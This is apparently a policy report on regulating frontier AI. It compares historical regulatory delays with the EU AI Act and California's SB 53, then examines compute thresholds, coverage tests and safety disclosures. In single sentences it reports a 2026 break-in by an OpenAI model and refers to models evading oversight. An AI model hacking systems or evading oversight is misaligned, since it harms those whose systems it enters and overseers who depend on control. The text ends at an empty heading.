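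In June 1896 the minister Henry Chaplin told the House of Commons that England was "greatly behind other countries," according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Chaplin listed the red flag among the rules still in force, although Motor Sport's *Red Flag* says that Parliament had dropped it in 1878. The speed limit alone made a car pointless. Parliament exempted light vehicles later that year, eight years after the Benz arrived, and Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles by 1914. The British car industry might have started slowly even without the act, because coal was cheap, steam engines were good, and the large engineering firms mostly stayed out.

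Recombinant DNA is a better example of early rules. Scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in 1973. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere observed this voluntary moratorium. The Asilomar meeting followed in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the initial response "remarkably swift."

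Acting quickly had drawbacks besides the narrow agenda that Asilomar's critics describe. The first guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so officials were slow to relax them when the danger turned out to be smaller than feared. That probably set research back by two or three years at most. The guidelines also depended on unusual conditions. The field was small, and its leading scientists raised the alarm themselves. The government could attach rules to the grants that paid for much of the work, whereas AI developers are mostly private companies spending their own money.

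Britain was late to regulate fertility clinics, but it limited embryo research long before scientists could reach the limit. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in England in July 1978. The government appointed a committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on growing embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Parliament enacted both in 1990, so fertility clinics had operated for 12 years without a statute. Researchers first kept human embryos alive in the laboratory for 13 days in 2016, 26 years after the 14-day limit became law.

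The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 fit the technology of its time but became outdated. It generally required police to get a warrant before reading a stored email, but only for the first 180 days. In 1986 storage was expensive and people downloaded their messages, so Congress could assume that anyone who left an email on a server for six months had abandoned it. That stopped being true once services such as Gmail, launched in 2004, let people keep all their email on the server. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant regardless of an email's age. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to put the same rule in the statute, but the bill did not pass the Senate.

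### What the cases have in common

The table separates the whole delay from the part that came after the triggering event. For steamboats, the count starts with the first explosions.

| Case | Problem visible by | Trigger | Rule adopted | Whole delay | Delay after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, first act | 1816 | *Moselle* explosion, April 1838 | July 1838: inspections, posted certificates | 22 years | Under 3 months |
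| Steamboats, second act | 1816 | Seven explosions in eight months | 1852: pressure tests, licensed engineers | 36 years | Under a year |
| Food and drug labels | 1879 | *The Jungle*, 1906 | June 1906: honest labels | 27 years | Months |
| Drug safety | 1933 | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | June 1938: proof of safety before sale | 5 years | Under a year |
| Car design | 1956 | General Motors scandal, March 1966 | September 1966: federal standards | 10 years | 6 months |
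| Cigarettes | Early 1950s | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | 1966: one-line warning | About 15 years | 2 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Berg letter, July 1974 | June 1976: research guidelines | 3 years | 2 years |
| Embryo research | 1978 | Warnock report, 1984 | 1990: licensing, 14-day limit | 12 years | 6 years |

In the first five rows, Congress acted within a year of the trigger, so nearly all of the delay came before the trigger. This counts against the view that legislatures are simply too slow. Congress let a drug bill sit for five years, then passed it within months once enough voters were angry. Until then, it had lacked a reason to put the bill ahead of other business or to overrule its opponents.

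A disaster does not always produce a law. The *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor* led to no federal safety rules. In Britain, boilers stood in crowded houses and under busy streets. Hansard's *Boiler Explosions Legislation* records one member of Parliament complaining in 1878 that explosions had killed 416 people since a select committee reported on the problem in 1871, and that Parliament had still done nothing. Legislators seem to respond less to deaths that come a few at a time than to the same number at once. Regulation can also come without a disaster, as the DNA and embryo rules show.

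Governments also tended to gather information before they imposed strict requirements. Britain's first Boiler Explosions Act, in 1882, led to official inquiries into accidents. After 17 years, the Board of Trade had held 1,189 inquiries, and Hansard records a supporter of compulsory inspection telling the Commons that "something more than moral pressure" was needed. Explosions were then killing about 30 people a year, roughly half the rate of the 1870s. The inquiries may have helped reduce deaths, or the two counts may have covered different boilers.

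In the American cases, a weak first law could last a long time. It took 14 years to get from posted boiler certificates to pressure tests and 32 years to get from drug labels to proof of safety. Those delays count against defending California's SB 53 as a first step. But Illinois added mandatory audits the year after SB 53 passed, much faster than either precedent.

The fame of these cases biases the pattern. People remember the sulfanilamide deaths because they were terrible and because a law followed. They are less likely to remember an invention that needed no law, or one that judges handled with old rules. Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a sensible way to look for lessons but cannot show how often delay does harm. Sometimes a problem shrinks while the government is still working on it. The Bridge cites the antitrust case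 against Microsoft, where new competitors to the company's web browser emerged before the case ended.

The table can also understate the delay, because a list of laws leaves out every harm that never led to a law, and those delays are the longest. A fairer test would pick technologies at random and follow each one. It would probably show fewer disasters and more variety than the table does.

### Measuring the delay for AI

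The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models. The member states' governments agreed on their own draft on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their draft included a short provision on general-purpose models but left the details for later.

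The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act added duties for developers of foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators settled on binding duties in December.

| Date | Lawmaking | A model released at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | OpenAI's GPT-3 (June 2020) |
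| December 2022 | EU governments agree on their draft | OpenAI's ChatGPT (six days earlier) |
| June 2023 | European Parliament adds duties for foundation models | OpenAI's GPT-4 (March) |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final act | Google's Gemini 1.0 (same week) |
| February 2024 | Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047 | Google's Gemini 1.5 (same month) |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Meta's Llama 3.1 (July) |
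| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | OpenAI's o1-preview (same month) |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | OpenAI's GPT-5 (five days later) |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (same day) |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | Google's Gemini 3 (the day before) |

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. That was 32 months after ChatGPT appeared and only weeks after the Commission published a code of practice explaining how to comply.

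The high-risk duties were in the first draft but have not yet begun. They were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amendment took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. If those dates hold, the duties for hiring software will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

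California moved faster. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Newsom signed SB 53 a little over 19 months later. The Legislature got SB 1047 to the governor in under seven months, and SB 53 became law 82 days after Wiener announced that it would become a transparency measure. Work on the expert report took up much of the time between those two periods.

AI changed a great deal in the nine months between the California veto and the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which describes some of the changes. Developers learned to get better answers by using more computing power when a model runs, as well as when they train it. Models became better at working as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test in their own field. The first change matters for the law because SB 53's threshold doesn't count the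 computing power models use when they run.

Measured in years, AI law has been quick. SB 53 took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's release, close to the pace of the DNA guidelines and much faster than the rules for steamboats or cars. It also came before any AI disaster on the scale of the *Moselle*. The law looks much slower when the delay is counted in model generations. In the 19 months between the two California bills, OpenAI alone released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. The western steamboat engine, by contrast, had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, as Langlois and colleagues note, so the pressure tests of 1852 still suited the machine, although many people had died during the long wait for them.

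A new model does not always need a new rule. A duty to report incidents applied to GPT-5 as easily as it would have applied to GPT-4.

The record supports a weaker claim than Downes's. Delay is common, but it has ranged from three years to more than thirty, and often had more to do with politics than with the speed of the technology. In the AI Act, for example, European lawmakers imposed duties on the newest and fastest-moving kind of AI less than three years after it surprised them, but postponed the rules for hiring software, which they had understood well enough to write in 2021.

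## Which developers and models a law covers

A law's duties apply only to the companies its definitions cover. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the first decisions in implementing SB 53. CSIS compared frontier AI laws and codes and found broad agreement on how to govern models but much less on which ones to cover.

A law can also cover a company without covering every incident involving its models. OpenAI is plainly a large frontier developer, but SB 53 did not cover a 2026 break-in by one of its models, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

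Legislators mainly use three tests. A compute threshold covers a model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A revenue threshold covers a company that earned more than a set amount. A capability test is based on what the model can do.

California, New York and Illinois use both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training uses more than 10^25 operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

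### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion weights for each token. By this rule, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

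Caputo (2025) explains that compute appealed to regulators because governments could see which companies were scaling up by tracking the resources they needed, and could roughly predict a model's capabilities from its inputs. The burden would also fall on a few large companies that could bear it.

California's failed SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

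SB 53 counts the computing used for a model's first round of training and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Counting these later stages matters more as their share of the computing grows. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that experts once expected pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to use about 99 percent of the computing. By mid-2025, outside observers estimated that the later stages used 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow.

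Some of the rules for counting training compute are still missing. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that the developer has to repeat. A recital in the AI Act counts the computing used for synthetic data, but SB 53 does not mention it. If states answer such questions differently, a model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another with the same threshold.

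*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that badly designed rules for counting cost or compute can invite gaming or discourage developers from reducing risk. For example, a developer just below a law's threshold would have a reason to skip extra safety training if that training counted toward the total.

### Duties on the company and duties on the model

SB 53 uses the compute threshold to define both frontier models and frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, according to the definition quoted in the National Law Review. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, possibly months before release, and the definition puts no time limit on that status.

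The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts toward Google DeepMind's total, even if DeepMind has few sales of its own. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in March does not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

Some duties apply to the company as a whole, and others to each model. A large frontier developer must have a single safety framework for the whole enterprise. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that this framework must address unreleased weights and internal use. The developer must also produce a model report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and an incident report when one of its frontier models is involved in an incident. The EU's Article 55 duties apply to each model with systemic risk.

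### Threshold drift

A fixed compute threshold covers less over time if developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on one scale and uses it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was about threefold. The table applies each rate to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

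| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, developers would need about 15 months to match a model that is at California's threshold today with one below the EU's threshold. At the slower rate, they would need about 25 months. Both rates are averages across many tests, and the compute needed for the skills that matter for a weapon or a cyberattack may fall at a different rate.

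Drift is already happening. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It therefore covers roughly what SB 53 counts. It may still leave out computing used for synthetic data or abandoned runs, so a model slightly under the threshold by Anthropic's count might be over it by a regulator's.

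If Anthropic releases another model below the 10^26 threshold, SB 53 still covers the company but imposes much less on the new model. The company stays covered because "most" implies that at least one Claude model exceeded the threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the larger Mythos and Fable models did.

| Duty under SB 53 | What it attaches to | Effect for a new model below 10^26 |
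|---|---|---|
| Publish a model report at release | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | Lapses |
| Report critical safety incidents | The developer's frontier models | Lapses |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The large developer's frontier models | Remains for the bigger models, but need not cover this one |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | The large developer's frontier models | Remains for the bigger models, but need not cover this one |
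| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | The company | Remains |

If a company had never trained a model above the threshold, none of the duties in the table would apply. New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so the result there should be much the same. In Europe, the Article 55 duties would still apply to any model above 10^25 operations. Kaplan noted that many Claude models used considerably less than 10^26. Any that used less than 10^25 would have only the lighter duties that the AI Act places on all general-purpose models, unless the Commission designated them as posing systemic risk.

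Anthropic can still publish reports on models the law does not cover, but California could not penalize it for stopping. The state's most detailed disclosure duty would then not apply to some of the most capable models on the market a year after the duty took effect.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, and companies are buying more of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a fixed threshold eventually to cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, which would leave a small staff of regulators with less time for each one.

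These two failures call for opposite corrections. The threshold should fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but it should rise as the largest training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the leading models. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk suggests the first purpose, while the name "frontier model" suggests the second.

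### Four hard cases

A developer might use its best model only inside the company, perhaps to do AI research. SB 53 covers such a model fairly well if the developer is large, because the safety framework must cover internal use and the state receives summaries of the risk. But the model report is due only at deployment, so the public may not learn that the model exists. A smaller frontier developer owes neither the framework nor the summaries. In the EU, the duties generally fall on companies that place a model on the market. A recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it is unclear how far this applies to a model used only internally.

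A small firm with a very capable model is harder to cover. A start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing can train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties, because investment does not count as revenue. If it stays below 10^26, then even a very capable model leaves it with no duties.

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. OpenAI was a large company, but a small one could presumably do the same. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The EU handles this case better because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, provided it notices the model.

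Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. SB 53 adds the computing used in a model's original training to that used in any later modification, so a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model. But a student trained from scratch is not obviously a modification of an existing model, and the definition does not add the teacher's training to the student's total. The EU's recital on synthetic data would count the computing that produced the teacher's outputs, which is usually small compared with the computing used to train the teacher.

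A legislature could close this gap by explicitly including distilled models. The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Such a clause works best when the same company owns both models, because a rival that collects the original model's answers through a paid account has good reason not to disclose it.

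Several of these problems apply to foreign developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. SB 53's definition includes foreign companies, and a group as large as Alibaba would easily meet the revenue test. But many of these models, including DeepSeek's V3, were trained with far fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10^26. California could fine the developer of a model above that threshold, but it might have trouble collecting from a company with no assets in the United States.

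A developer's duties do not pass to people who download copies of its model. An American firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model is a deployer, and becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm in Europe takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Few firms would approach either threshold, so a dangerous model could be in wide use without any company within the law's reach having to report on it.

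### Revising the number

California's statute requires the Department of Technology to send the Legislature recommended updates to the law's definitions every year. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the first deadline. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department to prefer simple definitions that a company can apply before it begins training and that outsiders can verify.

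Compute does well on the first of these and fairly well on the second. Kaplan's remark counts against it on the third, since he said that people who follow the industry closely had been guessing Claude's training compute and getting it wrong.

Lowering the threshold is the easiest revision. California's AB 1, introduced on December 7, 2026, would lower it to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By the arithmetic above, a tenfold cut gains between 15 and 25 months.

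The best objection to periodic revision is that it changes the threshold but keeps the same flawed proxy for a model's ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even an expertly maintained threshold will become a worse guide as more of a model's ability comes from the computing it uses when it runs. Revision is also slow. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall about 14 percent every month to keep tracking the same capability. California's department can only recommend a change, because the same 2025 amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

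### Testing for capability

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, so they could base coverage on capability directly. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines a capability requirement with measures of company size, such as a valuation above $10 billion or more than 500 AI staff. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) says a new commission would define the capability threshold. This design could cover a rich start-up with no revenue, regardless of how many operations it used to train its model.

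If a law covered models by capability, someone would have to choose the test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which each unit marks the same amount of improvement, the way each degree marks the same difference in temperature. A score can jump because a test suits a new model. This is a serious problem for forecasting but less so for law, because a regulator does not need to know how much better one model is than another if it can tell whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen.

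OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing developers' voluntary limits on pretraining loss, a more measurable yardstick that reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan finds it useful in research but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on pretraining loss alone would encourage developers to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

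In what is probably the best objection to capability tests, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under the law. Regulators depend on developers to do most of this looking. A capability test also can't provide the early answers California prefers, because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until its training is well under way.

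### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal, written before Ball joined the White House science office, is to regulate the company. They expect the list of frontier companies, and how much those companies spend, to change much more slowly than the models do. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative.

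They compare AI companies to banks. American law regulates drugs mostly one at a time, because a maker's later conduct does not usually make an existing drug more dangerous. A bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank is badly run, so many of the rules apply to the institution. Frontier AI is more like banking. A developer might let a rival government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and these are failures of the company rather than of any particular model.

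If a law covers the company, no one has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, either. The developer could regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. This would entirely solve the problem for the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

One objection is that companies would evade the law by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law can already treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. SB 53's rule on affiliates is a version of the first answer.

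Their other objection, which is much harder to answer, is that a rule for big spenders will miss developers well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. The problem gets worse over time because a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year and hardware gives 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $130 million a year later. The leading companies would still be covered because they keep spending more, but a newcomer could match last year's models while spending well below the threshold.

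Combining tests can widen a law or narrow it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes covering only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The proposal would not cover a small firm's model, or a large firm's model trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold, because a model must pass the compute test and its developer must pass one of the money tests.

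A better approach, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as a possible intermediate step, would cover any company that develops a large model and apply the duties to that company's risky activities in general. SB 53 already identifies companies this way. If its reporting duties covered all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, or all those about as capable as its frontier models, they would no longer lapse when training became more efficient.

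That amendment would not reach the small firm or the foreign laboratory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces the state's November 2026 recommendations, which call for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Standards that broad could cover the small firm, though they would place some burden on companies whose models pose little danger. They would not make it easier to collect a fine from a foreign laboratory.

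## Publishing safety plans and model reports

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a model report. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the approach "very light-touch." The statute specifies which subjects a company must write about but lets the company decide most of what to say about them.

### What the documents contain

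The statute's publication section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists ten topics that a developer's safety framework must cover. The most important are how the developer sets and measures thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including a model evading oversight. The remaining topics are standards and best practices, internal governance, and how the developer will update the framework, which it must review at least once a year.

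A smaller frontier developer's model report gives basic information: the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. These summaries don't have to explain the tests in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

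The EU requires different documents for different readers. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the models pose systemic risk, to keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and give a version to companies that build on the model. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks most providers to name the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content collected. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that signatories of the EU's code of practice must maintain a safety framework for the riskiest models and send the AI Office each update.

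California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, applies to companies of any size. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the law's 12 disclosure topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Main contents |
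|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | Public | Thresholds, safeguards, security, governance |
| Model report (SB 53) | All frontier developers | Public | Uses and limits; risk assessments if the developer is large |
| Training-data summary (AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians, with a few exemptions | Public | Sources, size, ownership and processing of data |
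| Training-content summary (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | Public | Main data sources, including web domains |
| Technical documentation (EU) | The same, except for some open-source models | AI Office on request; companies that build on the model | Design, training, testing, energy use |
| Safety framework (EU code of practice) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | AI Office | Risk assessment and safeguards |

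The training-data summaries have given little detail so far. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material and information from users, and lists around 2018 as the start of collection. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing might learn where to look, but AB 2013 does not expressly require developers to publish a searchable list of works.

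### Promises a company writes for itself

SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and does not prohibit any capability. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model with advanced biological skills unless its filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing, and a rival promises 90 percent. Both have described their approach, as the statute requires. If each then releases a model whose filters block 95 percent, only the first has broken the law, because a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework.

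If the first developer also announced that its filters had passed, it would violate a second rule, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. Another rule forbids such statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, and applies to smaller frontier developers too. Neither rule covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

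A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. It is unclear from the wording whether the developer can rely on the new version before publishing it. If it can, it could lower a threshold, release a model and reveal the change weeks later. The model report would make this harder to hide, since it is due by the day of release and must summarize what the developer did to follow its framework.

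The American Enterprise Institute credits the law with requiring developers to keep their safety commitments, but those commitments can be weak. In the findings that AGORA reproduces, the Legislature said that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care," yet the statute creates no general duty to do so. Ziosi and colleagues write that how detailed safety frameworks should be is one of the choices California still faces. Until it decides, a promise of "appropriate safeguards" may satisfy the law.

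### How a published document could change conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They concluded that for disclosure to work, people have to receive the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and act on it. The company that disclosed it then has to notice their reaction and change what it does. The most effective policies fit into what people and companies were already doing, as when investors consult a company's accounts before buying its shares.

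Buyers have only a weak reason to choose AI developers by how well they guard against catastrophic risk. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids food poisoning, but a hospital that buys its model from a careful developer is just as exposed to a pathogen that someone makes with a rival's model. Large customers may still read model reports to learn about reliability or security, but the benefit of lower catastrophic risk goes mostly to people other than the buyer.

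Some readers have better reasons than most people to study the safety plans and model reports that SB 53 requires. Investors could lose money if an accident led to lawsuits or a ban. Employees can compare the published plan with what their company actually does. Journalists and advocacy groups can compare the plan with the model report, and the attorney general can use any discrepancy to start a case. SB 53 therefore depends much more on a few specialized readers than on the general public.

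### Evidence from other disclosure laws

The best-known success of mandatory disclosure is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurants in 1998. Cities in the county made posting the grades mandatory at different times, which allowed Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie to estimate the effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent where posting was mandatory, and restaurants with an A took in about 6 percent more revenue. Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

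That last result has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was going to fall there anyway. The same method produced a similar "effect" in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may have changed how restaurants and diners behaved, but the evidence that they made anyone healthier is now weak.

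Report cards on surgeons seem to have done harm in New York and Pennsylvania, which in the early 1990s began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, used national Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but surgeons also began choosing healthier patients. Among patients who had a bypass, hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by about 4 to 5 percent. Overall, costs rose and sicker patients did worse.

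An AI developer could respond similarly by choosing easier tests. This would be simpler for a developer than for a surgeon, because SB 53 lets the company choose both the test and the threshold, while the states defined what counted as a death and tried to adjust for how sick each patient was.

Emissions reporting offers a more encouraging comparison. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes a federal appeals court decision that credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced greenhouse gas emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. But investors can compare companies' emissions reports because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, while safety frameworks have no common unit.

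Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest case against such laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argued that people mostly ignore disclosures, misunderstand the ones they read, and could not use them well even if they understood them. Each new form also leaves people less attention for the others. Legislators keep requiring more because disclosure looks like action and costs the government little. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), by Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, supports the first point. It tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the software license.

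This objection is strongest against disclosures meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions. A safety framework can work even if almost nobody reads it, because a single lawyer at an advocacy group can find a broken promise and publicize it. But the promise must be specific enough for the lawyer to tell whether the developer broke it.

### What developers have published so far

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of AI companies' openness, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies disclosed nothing about their training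 data, their models' risks or efforts to reduce those risks.

Some of the decline comes from changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and states that it made the criteria for several indicators stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies scored in both editions, Meta fell by 29 points and OpenAI by 14.

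Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, publicity alone will produce mediocre disclosure, which is a good argument for a legal minimum.

SB 53 took effect after this edition, and it may not raise the scores much because it requires little disclosure about training data, training compute, or how people use the models and with what effects, the subjects on which companies were most secretive. The law could make more difference at a company like xAI, if that company meets its thresholds, because a large frontier developer must now disclose information about its models' risks.

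The frameworks vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most cover weapons, hacking and advanced autonomous behavior, but they define risk levels differently and call for tests at different intervals. One company might promise to delete a model's weights in an emergency, while another might promise only to pause development. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52 percent.

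### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

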